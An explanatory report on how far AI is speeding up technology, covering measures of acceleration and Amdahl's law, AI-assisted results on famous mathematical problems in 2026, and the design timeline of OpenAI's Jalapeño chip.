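# Whether AI is speeding up energy, chips, weapons, neurotechnology and nanotechnology

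## What counts as accelerating a technology

Scientists and engineers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to develop many technologies. Models screen candidate materials, predict protein structures and write a large part of the software at some companies. Using AI does not necessarily make a technology arrive sooner or improve faster than it otherwise would, and the effect seems to differ a great deal between fields.

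Mathematics has moved fastest. AI systems now settle problems that had been open for decades, sometimes in days. The 2026 results listed in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) include a proof that solutions to one form of the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. Nuclear reactors, chip factories and brain implants still take years. A reactor costs billions of dollars and an advanced chip plant tens of billions, and *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) calls rapid adoption unrealistic for anything that needs so much money and central planning.

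Reactor engineers can buy much the same AI models as mathematicians, so most of the difference in how much AI speeds up their fields probably comes from the work itself. Some of it comes from people using "accelerate" for four quite different claims.

### Use, tasks, products and trends

The weakest claim is that people in a field use AI at all. Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how fast the work gets done. A company could reach the same share by using software that was cheaper than its staff but no faster.

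A task speed-up is how many times faster people finish one step of research or development with AI than without it. In an example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, while the company would normally expect this to take two to three days of work. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a task speed-up of roughly 8 to 12.

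End-to-end development time runs from the start of a project to a working product in use. It can span decades. University researchers discovered magnetic resonance in the 1940s, and the first medical MRI scanners took another three decades. If a tool had brought those scanners into hospitals after twenty years, it would have shortened the end-to-end development time. A tool that only made the physicists' calculations ten times faster might have had little effect on when the scanners arrived.

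Trend acceleration, a lasting rise in the rate at which a technology's cost or performance improves, is the most demanding of the four. Genewein and colleagues note that better hardware has multiplied the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades. If AI raised that figure to 1.8 permanently, that would be trend acceleration. The best-known recent claim of this kind is about AI development itself, though it covers only one year, a short time for judging whether a change is lasting. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers credited much of the change to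 help from AI.

These claims are easy to confuse. Researchers in a field can use AI heavily without working any faster, and they can do some tasks much faster without finishing a product earlier. One product can also arrive early without changing the trend, if its successor takes as long as ever.

### Amdahl's law

How much a fast step helps depends on how much of the project it occupies. Suppose that a project's steps follow one another, that AI speeds up steps which used to take a share p of the total time, and that it makes them s times faster. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The accelerated share shrinks to p/s. The speed-up of the whole, S, is the old total divided by the new one:

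S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 considered how much a program gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-assisted work. AI agents take the place of processors, and human thought about unfamiliar problems is the part that more agents cannot speed up.

If design takes three years of a ten-year project (p = 0.3) and AI makes it ten times faster, design then takes about four months, the other seven years are unchanged, and S is about 1.37. If the accelerated steps had taken nine of the ten years, the same tenfold gain would have given an S of about 5.3 and a project of less than two years.

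| Share of time that AI speeds up (p) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Limit as s grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

The last column is 1/(1 − p), the limit on the overall speedup even if the accelerated steps take no time. For the project with p = 0.3, speeding up those steps a hundredfold instead of tenfold makes the whole project only about 4 percent faster. Keeping the speedup at tenfold but using AI on more of the steps, so that p rises to 0.5, makes it about a third faster. A much better model can therefore speed up a project less than a modest one that works on more of it.

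A large share of the work of developing a physical technology is often slow. After a scientific proof of concept, the technology must be engineered, made affordable, manufactured and accepted by its users, and Stanford University gives examples of technologies that stalled at each stage. Early supercomputers with superconducting parts worked, for instance, but they needed liquid helium for cooling and lost out to cheaper machines. Validation, which means testing whether a proposed result works, also has physical limits, because chemical reactions take time and so does moving heavy objects.

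The law assumes a fixed list of steps, but AI may change the list. If a simulation is good enough to spare a company one round of prototypes, it saves time in the part of the work that the formula assumes can't be sped up. People can also rearrange their work. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time. If research needed code and other work in strict proportion, faster coding could at most double the output of both, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. The rise in code output was well above that limit, which suggests that the mix of work changed.

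Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, therefore used a more flexible formula from economics, U = M^β. Here M is how many times more code is written, β is the share of time that coding used to take, and U is how many times more a researcher gets done. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. Kwa (2026) lowers this to roughly 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code and people use it to write code they barely need, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. Research as a whole speeds up by less than U, because experiments need computing power as well as researchers. If U were 2.8, eight times the code would make research about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic also says that human review of the code has become a new bottleneck.

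Reactor construction is harder to rearrange than a programmer's week, because more design work can't replace a finished pressure vessel.

### The counterfactual

Saying that AI shortened a project means comparing it with a counterfactual, the same project in the same years without AI. A company that reports its own speed-up can seldom make that comparison, because nobody builds the same chip twice, once with AI and once without. The company instead compares this year with an earlier one, and much else has changed in between. At AI laboratories, for example, the supply of computing power is roughly tripling every year. Kwa estimates that this alone raises the effective input to research by about 1.6 times a year.

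Staff's own estimates are not a reliable measure of how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

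The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR thinks programmers now probably gain from them. It has had trouble measuring by how much, because programmers become less willing to work without AI as it becomes more useful. When METR began a second experiment in August 2025, between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they were holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden it. The estimated time savings were 18 percent for programmers who had returned from the first experiment and 4 percent for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, since the programmers who stayed out and the tasks held back are the ones with the most to gain from AI.

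People also choose different work when some of it takes less time. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median self-reported gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of the work, depending on the wording of the question. A researcher may build an elaborate dashboard in an afternoon and be right that it would once have taken weeks, although nobody would have built it without AI. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in April 2026, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a human four years. The company presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes should be compared with leaving the errors in place. We can therefore learn little from the four-year estimate about how much sooner anything else arrived.

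Outsiders also may not get to see the best evidence of acceleration. METR had access to internal data and staff when it wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Makers of chips and weapons have at least as much reason to keep their schedules secret.

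### Research and demand

AI can speed up a technology through research or through demand. In the research channel, AI does some of the research and engineering or helps people do it. In the demand channel, the AI industry speeds up a technology by paying for it, as it does with chips and power plants, no matter who does the research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown by roughly 2.5 times a year over the past decade.

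Purchases can lower costs because manufacturers learn from production. Since a study of aircraft in 1936, researchers have observed that the unit cost of many products falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. Economists call this a learning curve, an experience curve or Wright's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested forecasts from such curves on 51 products and technologies and found that they worked reasonably well. In its simplest form the relation is

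y = y₀ + ωx

where y is the logarithm of unit cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production, y₀ is the starting value and ω, normally negative, is the slope.

Suppose a product becomes 20 percent cheaper each time cumulative production doubles. If each doubling takes four years, the cost falls by about 5 percent a year. If orders from AI companies shorten the doubling time to two years, the cost falls by about 11 percent a year. That would be trend acceleration for as long as the orders kept up, even though AI would have done none of the research. Such demand may matter most for a young technology, whose first units cost too much for ordinary customers.

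The learning curve is weaker evidence that production causes costs to fall. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so falling costs may be causing the growth in production. And where production grows at a steady rate, as it does for many of the products Lafond and colleagues studied, a learning curve gives much the same forecasts as assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of how much people buy. Cost data alone are therefore often not enough to determine how much purchases contributed to the decline.

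Research productivity, the amount of improvement a field gets from a given research effort, tends to decline as the field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that sustaining Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI could therefore make every chip researcher much more productive and still only keep the trend steady. A chart of chip improvement would then show no acceleration, even though progress would have slowed without AI.

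Genewein and colleagues argue that training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, whereas a company with enough computing power could start 18 times as many artificial ones within hours or weeks. They grant that this covers only the thinking. The experiments still have to run, and they belong to the share 1 − p in Amdahl's law, the part of the work that is not sped up.

### What would count as evidence

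Records of who or what did the work are enough to show that a field uses AI. Showing that AI speeds up a task requires a controlled comparison, timing people on similar tasks with and without AI. For end-to-end development time, the useful evidence is the dates when a project began, when its design went to the factory, and when its first unit worked for a customer. These dates are useful only when compared with those of similar projects that made little use of AI. This method is rougher than an experiment because no two reactors, for example, are quite alike, but there is rarely a better one for large machines.

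Showing that a trend has accelerated requires cost or performance data covering several years before and after the supposed change. Even in AI, where data are plentiful, the research organisation Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for one of the measures it used to look for a change of pace in AI capabilities. It found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

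The same questions apply to a chip, a reactor, a battery, a drone or a brain implant. Which step did AI speed up, and by how much? What share of the total time did that step take? Did the product reach its users sooner, or the field improve faster, than it would have without AI? If so, did the gain come from work that AI did or from money that the AI industry spent?

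## Mathematical problems solved and proofs checked by AI

Until recently, AI did little with well-known conjectures, which are mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the right area might have got any one of these results in a few months.

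A year later AI was settling conjectures that had defeated experts for decades.

### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more such pairs than he had predicted. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, accepted the disproof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he pointed out that the model had used difficult mathematics that people had developed, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

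The Jacobian conjecture was settled in July. It concerns functions that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or squeezes the space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always undo the first, so the first never sends two different points to the same place.

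Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Several well-known mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain errors, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on social media. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It is a function F in three dimensions that sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

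P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y vanishes, so F gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, and both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. Therefore

P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Q = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

F sends both points to the same place, so no function can undo it. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) goes there too, because changing the signs of x and y leaves P unchanged and reverses the signs of Q and R.

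The last step is to check that the determinant is constant. Replacing x, y and z by x/t, ty and t²z, where t is any nonzero number, multiplies P, Q and R by t², t and 1/t. This scales volume by t² in both the inputs and the outputs, so the determinant is the same at the old point and the new one. Choosing t = x moves any point with x ≠ 0 to one with x = 1, so only x = 0 and x = 1 need checking. When x = 0, the only nonzero product in the determinant is −(1 × 1 × 2) = −2. The case x = 1 takes about a page of algebra, in which every term containing y or z cancels, again leaving −2.

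Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to Alpöge. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that by the time he woke up the next morning, someone had already checked the counterexample in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. The counterexample had been hard to find because it meant searching an enormous number of possible formulas, and the conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, who was less impressed than most, argues in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* that a counterexample is a much smaller result than a proof of the conjecture would have been, and mostly shows that there are a lot of polynomials.

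### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time.

The initial idea came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who realised that a carefully chosen outside force, which the Clay version of the problem permits, might make a fluid blow up. The mathematician Terence Tao explained their strategy in a September 2026 post. The strategy adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, and the slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it dominates, just in time for the next one.

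Tristan Buckmaster took up this approach with Alpöge about a year before the solution appeared. They used AI models to work through the possibilities. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they found a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Lean verified the proof, but the models' English explanation was barely readable, so the pair began rewriting it. On 8 September, before they had finished, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

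Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to this method only after hearing rumours of the pair's work, and that its model then finished the job from a single prompt. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* details the allegations. OpenAI denied them all, the magazine reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

The dispute matters more for who gets credit than for whether AI sped up the work, because an AI model completed the proof either way. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa already had a promising approach, so the problem was unlikely to stay unsolved for another two centuries without AI. Nobody can tell whether specialists would have finished the proof on their own in a few years or got stuck at the last step.

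Many experts also think of the problem without an outside force, so the September proof may look like a loophole to them. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations, also made with heavy use of AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes this proof as readable but incomplete.

### Two results about the limits of computation

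On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results, most of which its model had produced from a single prompt. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also give efficient methods for a huge class of other problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible. For many NP-hard problems, they settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that, for many of these problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is also NP-hard.

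OpenAI supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the construction in the proof completely new, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Her assessment counts against the idea that AI only recombines what people have already done.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis, the time any method needs must grow like 2 raised to some fixed multiple of n. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof, and Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential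 Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

Two companies reached the same result in the same month, after people had believed the opposite for a quarter of a century. Luck is an unlikely explanation for this, unless one company had heard about the other's work.

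### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that amounts to a tight limit on the formula's error. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error to roughly a million.

Riemann's own statement was about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. The inputs at which this function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how the count of primes up to x deviates from the estimate. Each relevant zero adds a wave to the count, and a zero with real part β adds a wave that grows roughly like x^β. The hypothesis says that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, so no wave grows faster than roughly the square root of x.

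In August 2026, a staff member at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the first serious attempt by an AI. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude did not find a proof, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

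OpenAI's October release then included a proof of the weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", that the zeros all stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof relied on, called it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

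On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. **A ceiling on certain sums over primes.** For any small ε, the proof constructs sums that stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as one likes. This is the hard part. It links together about √x "theta lifts", which carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another.
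2. **No zeros to the right of the line.** A zero with real part above 1/2 would leave a trace in those sums that is too large for the ceiling. Since ε can be as small as necessary, this excludes every such zero, however close to the line.
3. **No zeros to the left.** The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero on the left with one on the right. As there are none on the right, there can be none on the left, and all of them lie on the line.

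According to Alpöge's own note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Alpöge writes that Claude then made dozens of surprising contributions, including the length of the chain of theta lifts, and "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. The note's timeline covers 41 days, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November, though Alpöge had been working with Claude for months.

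Alpöge released only the Lean code for the proof, about 17 million lines, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Checking such a proof involves confirming that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code runs without errors, that it proves that exact statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified all four the next day. Several independently written programs accepted the proof, and one checked all of it in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

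Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the generalised hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers using AI models had found problems in it.

### Linear programming

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost, within limits such as budgets and capacities. Its permitted solutions form a many-dimensional polyhedron, and if there is a best solution, one can usually be found at a corner. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, moves from corner to corner along the edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked how long the shortest path along the edges between two corners might have to be. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a later and weaker form of his guess, was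 that a reasonably short path always exists.

On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture produced by AI. The proof assistant Lean verified the disproof, and Gil Kalai (2026) discusses it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. It shows that for some polyhedra even the shortest route along the edges is too long for the simplex method to be efficient, whatever rule the method uses to choose edges.

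OpenAI's AI also found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Such an algorithm is efficient, and its number of arithmetic steps depends on how many variables and constraints there are, not on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this problem and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture the two big open problems in optimisation.

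### Formalising known proofs

AI has also formalised existing proofs, which means translating them into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced that it had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026), dozens of agents directed by the company's staff finished the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

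Before AI, formalising a single theorem that the classification depends on took six years, according to *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Georges Gonthier and colleagues, 2013). That is about 90 times as long as the 24 days Axiom took for a far larger job. Some of the difference must come from better software and the libraries of formal mathematics built since 2013, but it is hard to believe that most of it does.

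Benchmark scores rose over roughly the same period. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems with known answers. When its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision can't account for a gap that large. The benchmark measures what models can do, but it is weak evidence of how much sooner new mathematics arrives.

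### How good the evidence of acceleration is

The old open problems are better evidence than the benchmark, because there is a record of how mathematicians did on them without AI. Clay published its seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians solved one in the next 26 years. AI then helped to solve two more in 73 days, or one if the September proof for fluids counts as a loophole. The Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and linear programming were also on a list of 18 problems that Stephen Smale drew up in 1998, and neither his list nor Clay's could have been chosen to make AI look good.

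Quick checking also matters. If a proof took five years to referee, most of the 2026 results would still be unconfirmed. Reactors and medicines have no equivalent of a program that can check a finished proof in half an hour.

Forecasts give another rough estimate of when the proof would have come without AI. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before one was announced. He adds that many of them do not keep their predictions up to date, so informed people probably expected it somewhat earlier. The forecasters knew about AI, so their estimates for a world without it would presumably have been later.

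The age of a problem overstates the effort people have put into solving it. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, May 2026) found that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis because it was so intimidating. AI has no career to risk by spending a month on a failed attempt, so some of its advantage may come from trying problems that mathematicians avoid. This still produces results sooner, but it is different from doing the same work faster.

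Failures are also harder to find than successes, and full tallies like the one for AlphaEvolve are rare. A model with 377 results would have a success rate of about 94% if it had tried 400 problems, but under 1% if it had tried 40,000. The proofs would be valid either way, but a low success rate would make it harder to predict whether AI can solve the next problem that somebody needs solved.

The successes might also be the famous problems that happened to suit AI. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks this suspicion was reasonable until November. Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. His argument seems right for mathematics, although one problem named in advance is a small sample.

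Lean verifies the code but not any accompanying explanation in English, which may be wrong. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof. Torres also notes that, as of 12 November, nobody had run the stricter tests on many of OpenAI's October results.

AI has produced large task speed-ups in mathematics and, for particular theorems, has greatly shortened end-to-end development time. Trend acceleration also looks likely, but the run of major results began only in May 2026.

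### Solving and understanding

Many mathematicians say that solving problems is only part of their work. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), Jeremy Avigad calls problem-solving a narrow view of what they do. Blumberg compares an unexplained answer to a stone tablet announcing that cancer can be cured, which would be little use to anyone who wanted to know how. Mathew said of the Jacobian counterexample that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

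In a post of 3 September, Tao warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians often value a hard problem for the methods they invent while trying to solve it, and they may lose interest once they know the answer.

Mathematicians have taken widely varying amounts of time to understand these proofs. Tao ranked the three big results of 20 November by how well people had "digested" them in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A blow-up proof for the unforced Euler equations, already in readable form, came first, and the Riemann proof came last. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline seemed insane and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take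 years. But number theorists had largely understood the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, and the simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis took only days to understand.

The size of the speed-up depends on what counts as finished. AI did most of the slow work on the Riemann hypothesis if the goal is a correct proof. If the goal is an explanation that other mathematicians can use, the project is still under way, and by Amdahl's law the time people take to read the proof limits the overall speed-up.

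Buzzard suggested in July that people would keep the job of asking good questions, which he found machines "abysmal" at. That may be true for now. But he also said then that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, and that judgement was out of date four months later.

### Effects on technology

Almost none of these results changes a technology directly. The Jacobian counterexample and the unit distance result have no obvious engineering use. Tao wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because engineers and forecasters already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that a better count of the primes, which is what the hypothesis is about, does not help break RSA encryption, which requires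 finding two particular primes. Many theorems assumed the hypothesis, so the proof mostly confirms what number theorists already relied on.

The results about computation are closer to practical use, but their effects are easy to overstate. The Unique Games proof shows algorithm designers where to stop looking for better methods. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes the support for many claims that other problems are hard, but the new method is only guaranteed to be faster on sufficiently large problems, which may be larger than any that people need to solve. Linear programming is the most promising case, since airlines, factories and power grids all use it. But existing software solves most of their problems quickly, and a method with a better theoretical guarantee can easily be slower in practice.

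Formalisation may matter more than any of the theorems. The same tools can prove that software or a circuit does what its designers intended, but writing such proofs takes so much work that most engineers have not tried. If agents can formalise 15,000 pages of group theory in 24 days, the work required should fall sharply. The mathematical results have generally had no practical consequences. The main exception is the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

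## Chip design and OpenAI's Jalapeño processor

A chip consists of code and drawings until it goes to the factory, and engineers can test much of it on computers, so AI should help chip designers more than reactor builders. The best-documented recent case is Jalapeño, a processor that OpenAI designed to run language models. OpenAI says the design took nine months, about half the usual time, and partly credits its own models. Most of the chips will arrive about two years after that.

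### How engineers design a chip

Engineers first design the chip's architecture, deciding what kinds of calculating units it will have, how much memory it needs and how data will move between them. They then write the logic code, known as RTL (register-transfer level), in a language such as SystemVerilog. RTL looks like an ordinary program, but it describes what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock.

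Verification means checking that this code does what the architects intended. Engineers simulate the circuits on huge numbers of test inputs and use formal methods to prove that certain errors can't happen. They also load the design into emulators, machines that imitate the finished chip fast enough to run real software. Synopsys (2026), which sells such tools, describes how AMD used all three methods on its MI455X graphics processor, with emulation models of up to 20 billion logic gates. A missed bug can delay a chip by months, because the factory may have to make it again. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14 percent of chip projects got the chip right on the first attempt.

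In physical layout, software turns the code into logic gates, and engineers use more software to place the gates on the chip and wire them together. If a signal takes too long to cross the chip, they rearrange the layout or change the code. They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

The factory takes months to return the first working samples, called first silicon. Engineers run software on these samples to look for faults, and often send back a revised design. They also have to show that the chip is reliable before the factory mass-produces it.

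AI can help with every step before tape-out. It can write code, choose which tests to run first and try many more circuits and layouts than engineers have time for. After tape-out, it can write software for the chip and help trace faults, but better design tools do not make the factory return samples faster.

### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The company believes no one has ever developed an advanced, high-performance ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit, a chip designed for one kind of work) faster. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that OpenAI invited to its laboratory to test the chip.

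Both counts end with the tape-out in November 2025, but they start at different points. SemiAnalysis counts from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. OpenAI counts from the first logic code, according to ServeTheHome's (2026) live coverage of its engineers' talk at the Hot Chips conference in August. The engineers must therefore have begun writing the code around February 2025, after about seven months of hiring and work on the architecture. The count would be even longer if it started when Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, joined the company. He joined in November 2023, according to a profile on Icebreaker Labs.

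| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the design team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First logic code |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers begin testing the first chips |
| August 2026 | A revised version is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | Planned first use in OpenAI's data centres |
| End of 2027 | Most of the planned output |

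OpenAI also described the nine months as the time "from design to production", but production had not begun. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported in August that the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026.

Nine months is still very fast. Tom's Hardware puts the usual ASIC design time at one and a half to two years, and the headline claim in Roach (2026), *‘This is how AI should be used’*, is that OpenAI cut typical timelines in half. But if the usual figure includes architecture work, it should be compared with about a year for Jalapeño, and the saving is smaller.

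### What AI contributed

The most precise figures are for the chip's arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI credits AI with making the matrix engine 10 percent smaller and the vector units 8 percent smaller. The matrix engine multiplies large grids of numbers, which takes up most of a language model's running time. The vector units apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at once.

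In November OpenAI published a longer account, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). According to this summary, the engineers began using GPT-4o in early 2025. It also describes a redesigned multiplier that took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The summary gives the saving for the vector unit as 13 percent, not 8. The higher figure covers only standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers use to build logic, so the two figures may measure different things.

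Shrinking these blocks by a tenth shrinks the whole chip by less, because they fill only part of it. If the vector units and the matrix engine together filled 40 percent of the main die, for example, the saving would be about 4 percent of the die. OpenAI explains in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the smaller circuits let the team fit more computing performance into the chip on schedule. The team seems to have used this part of AI's help to improve the chip rather than to finish it sooner.

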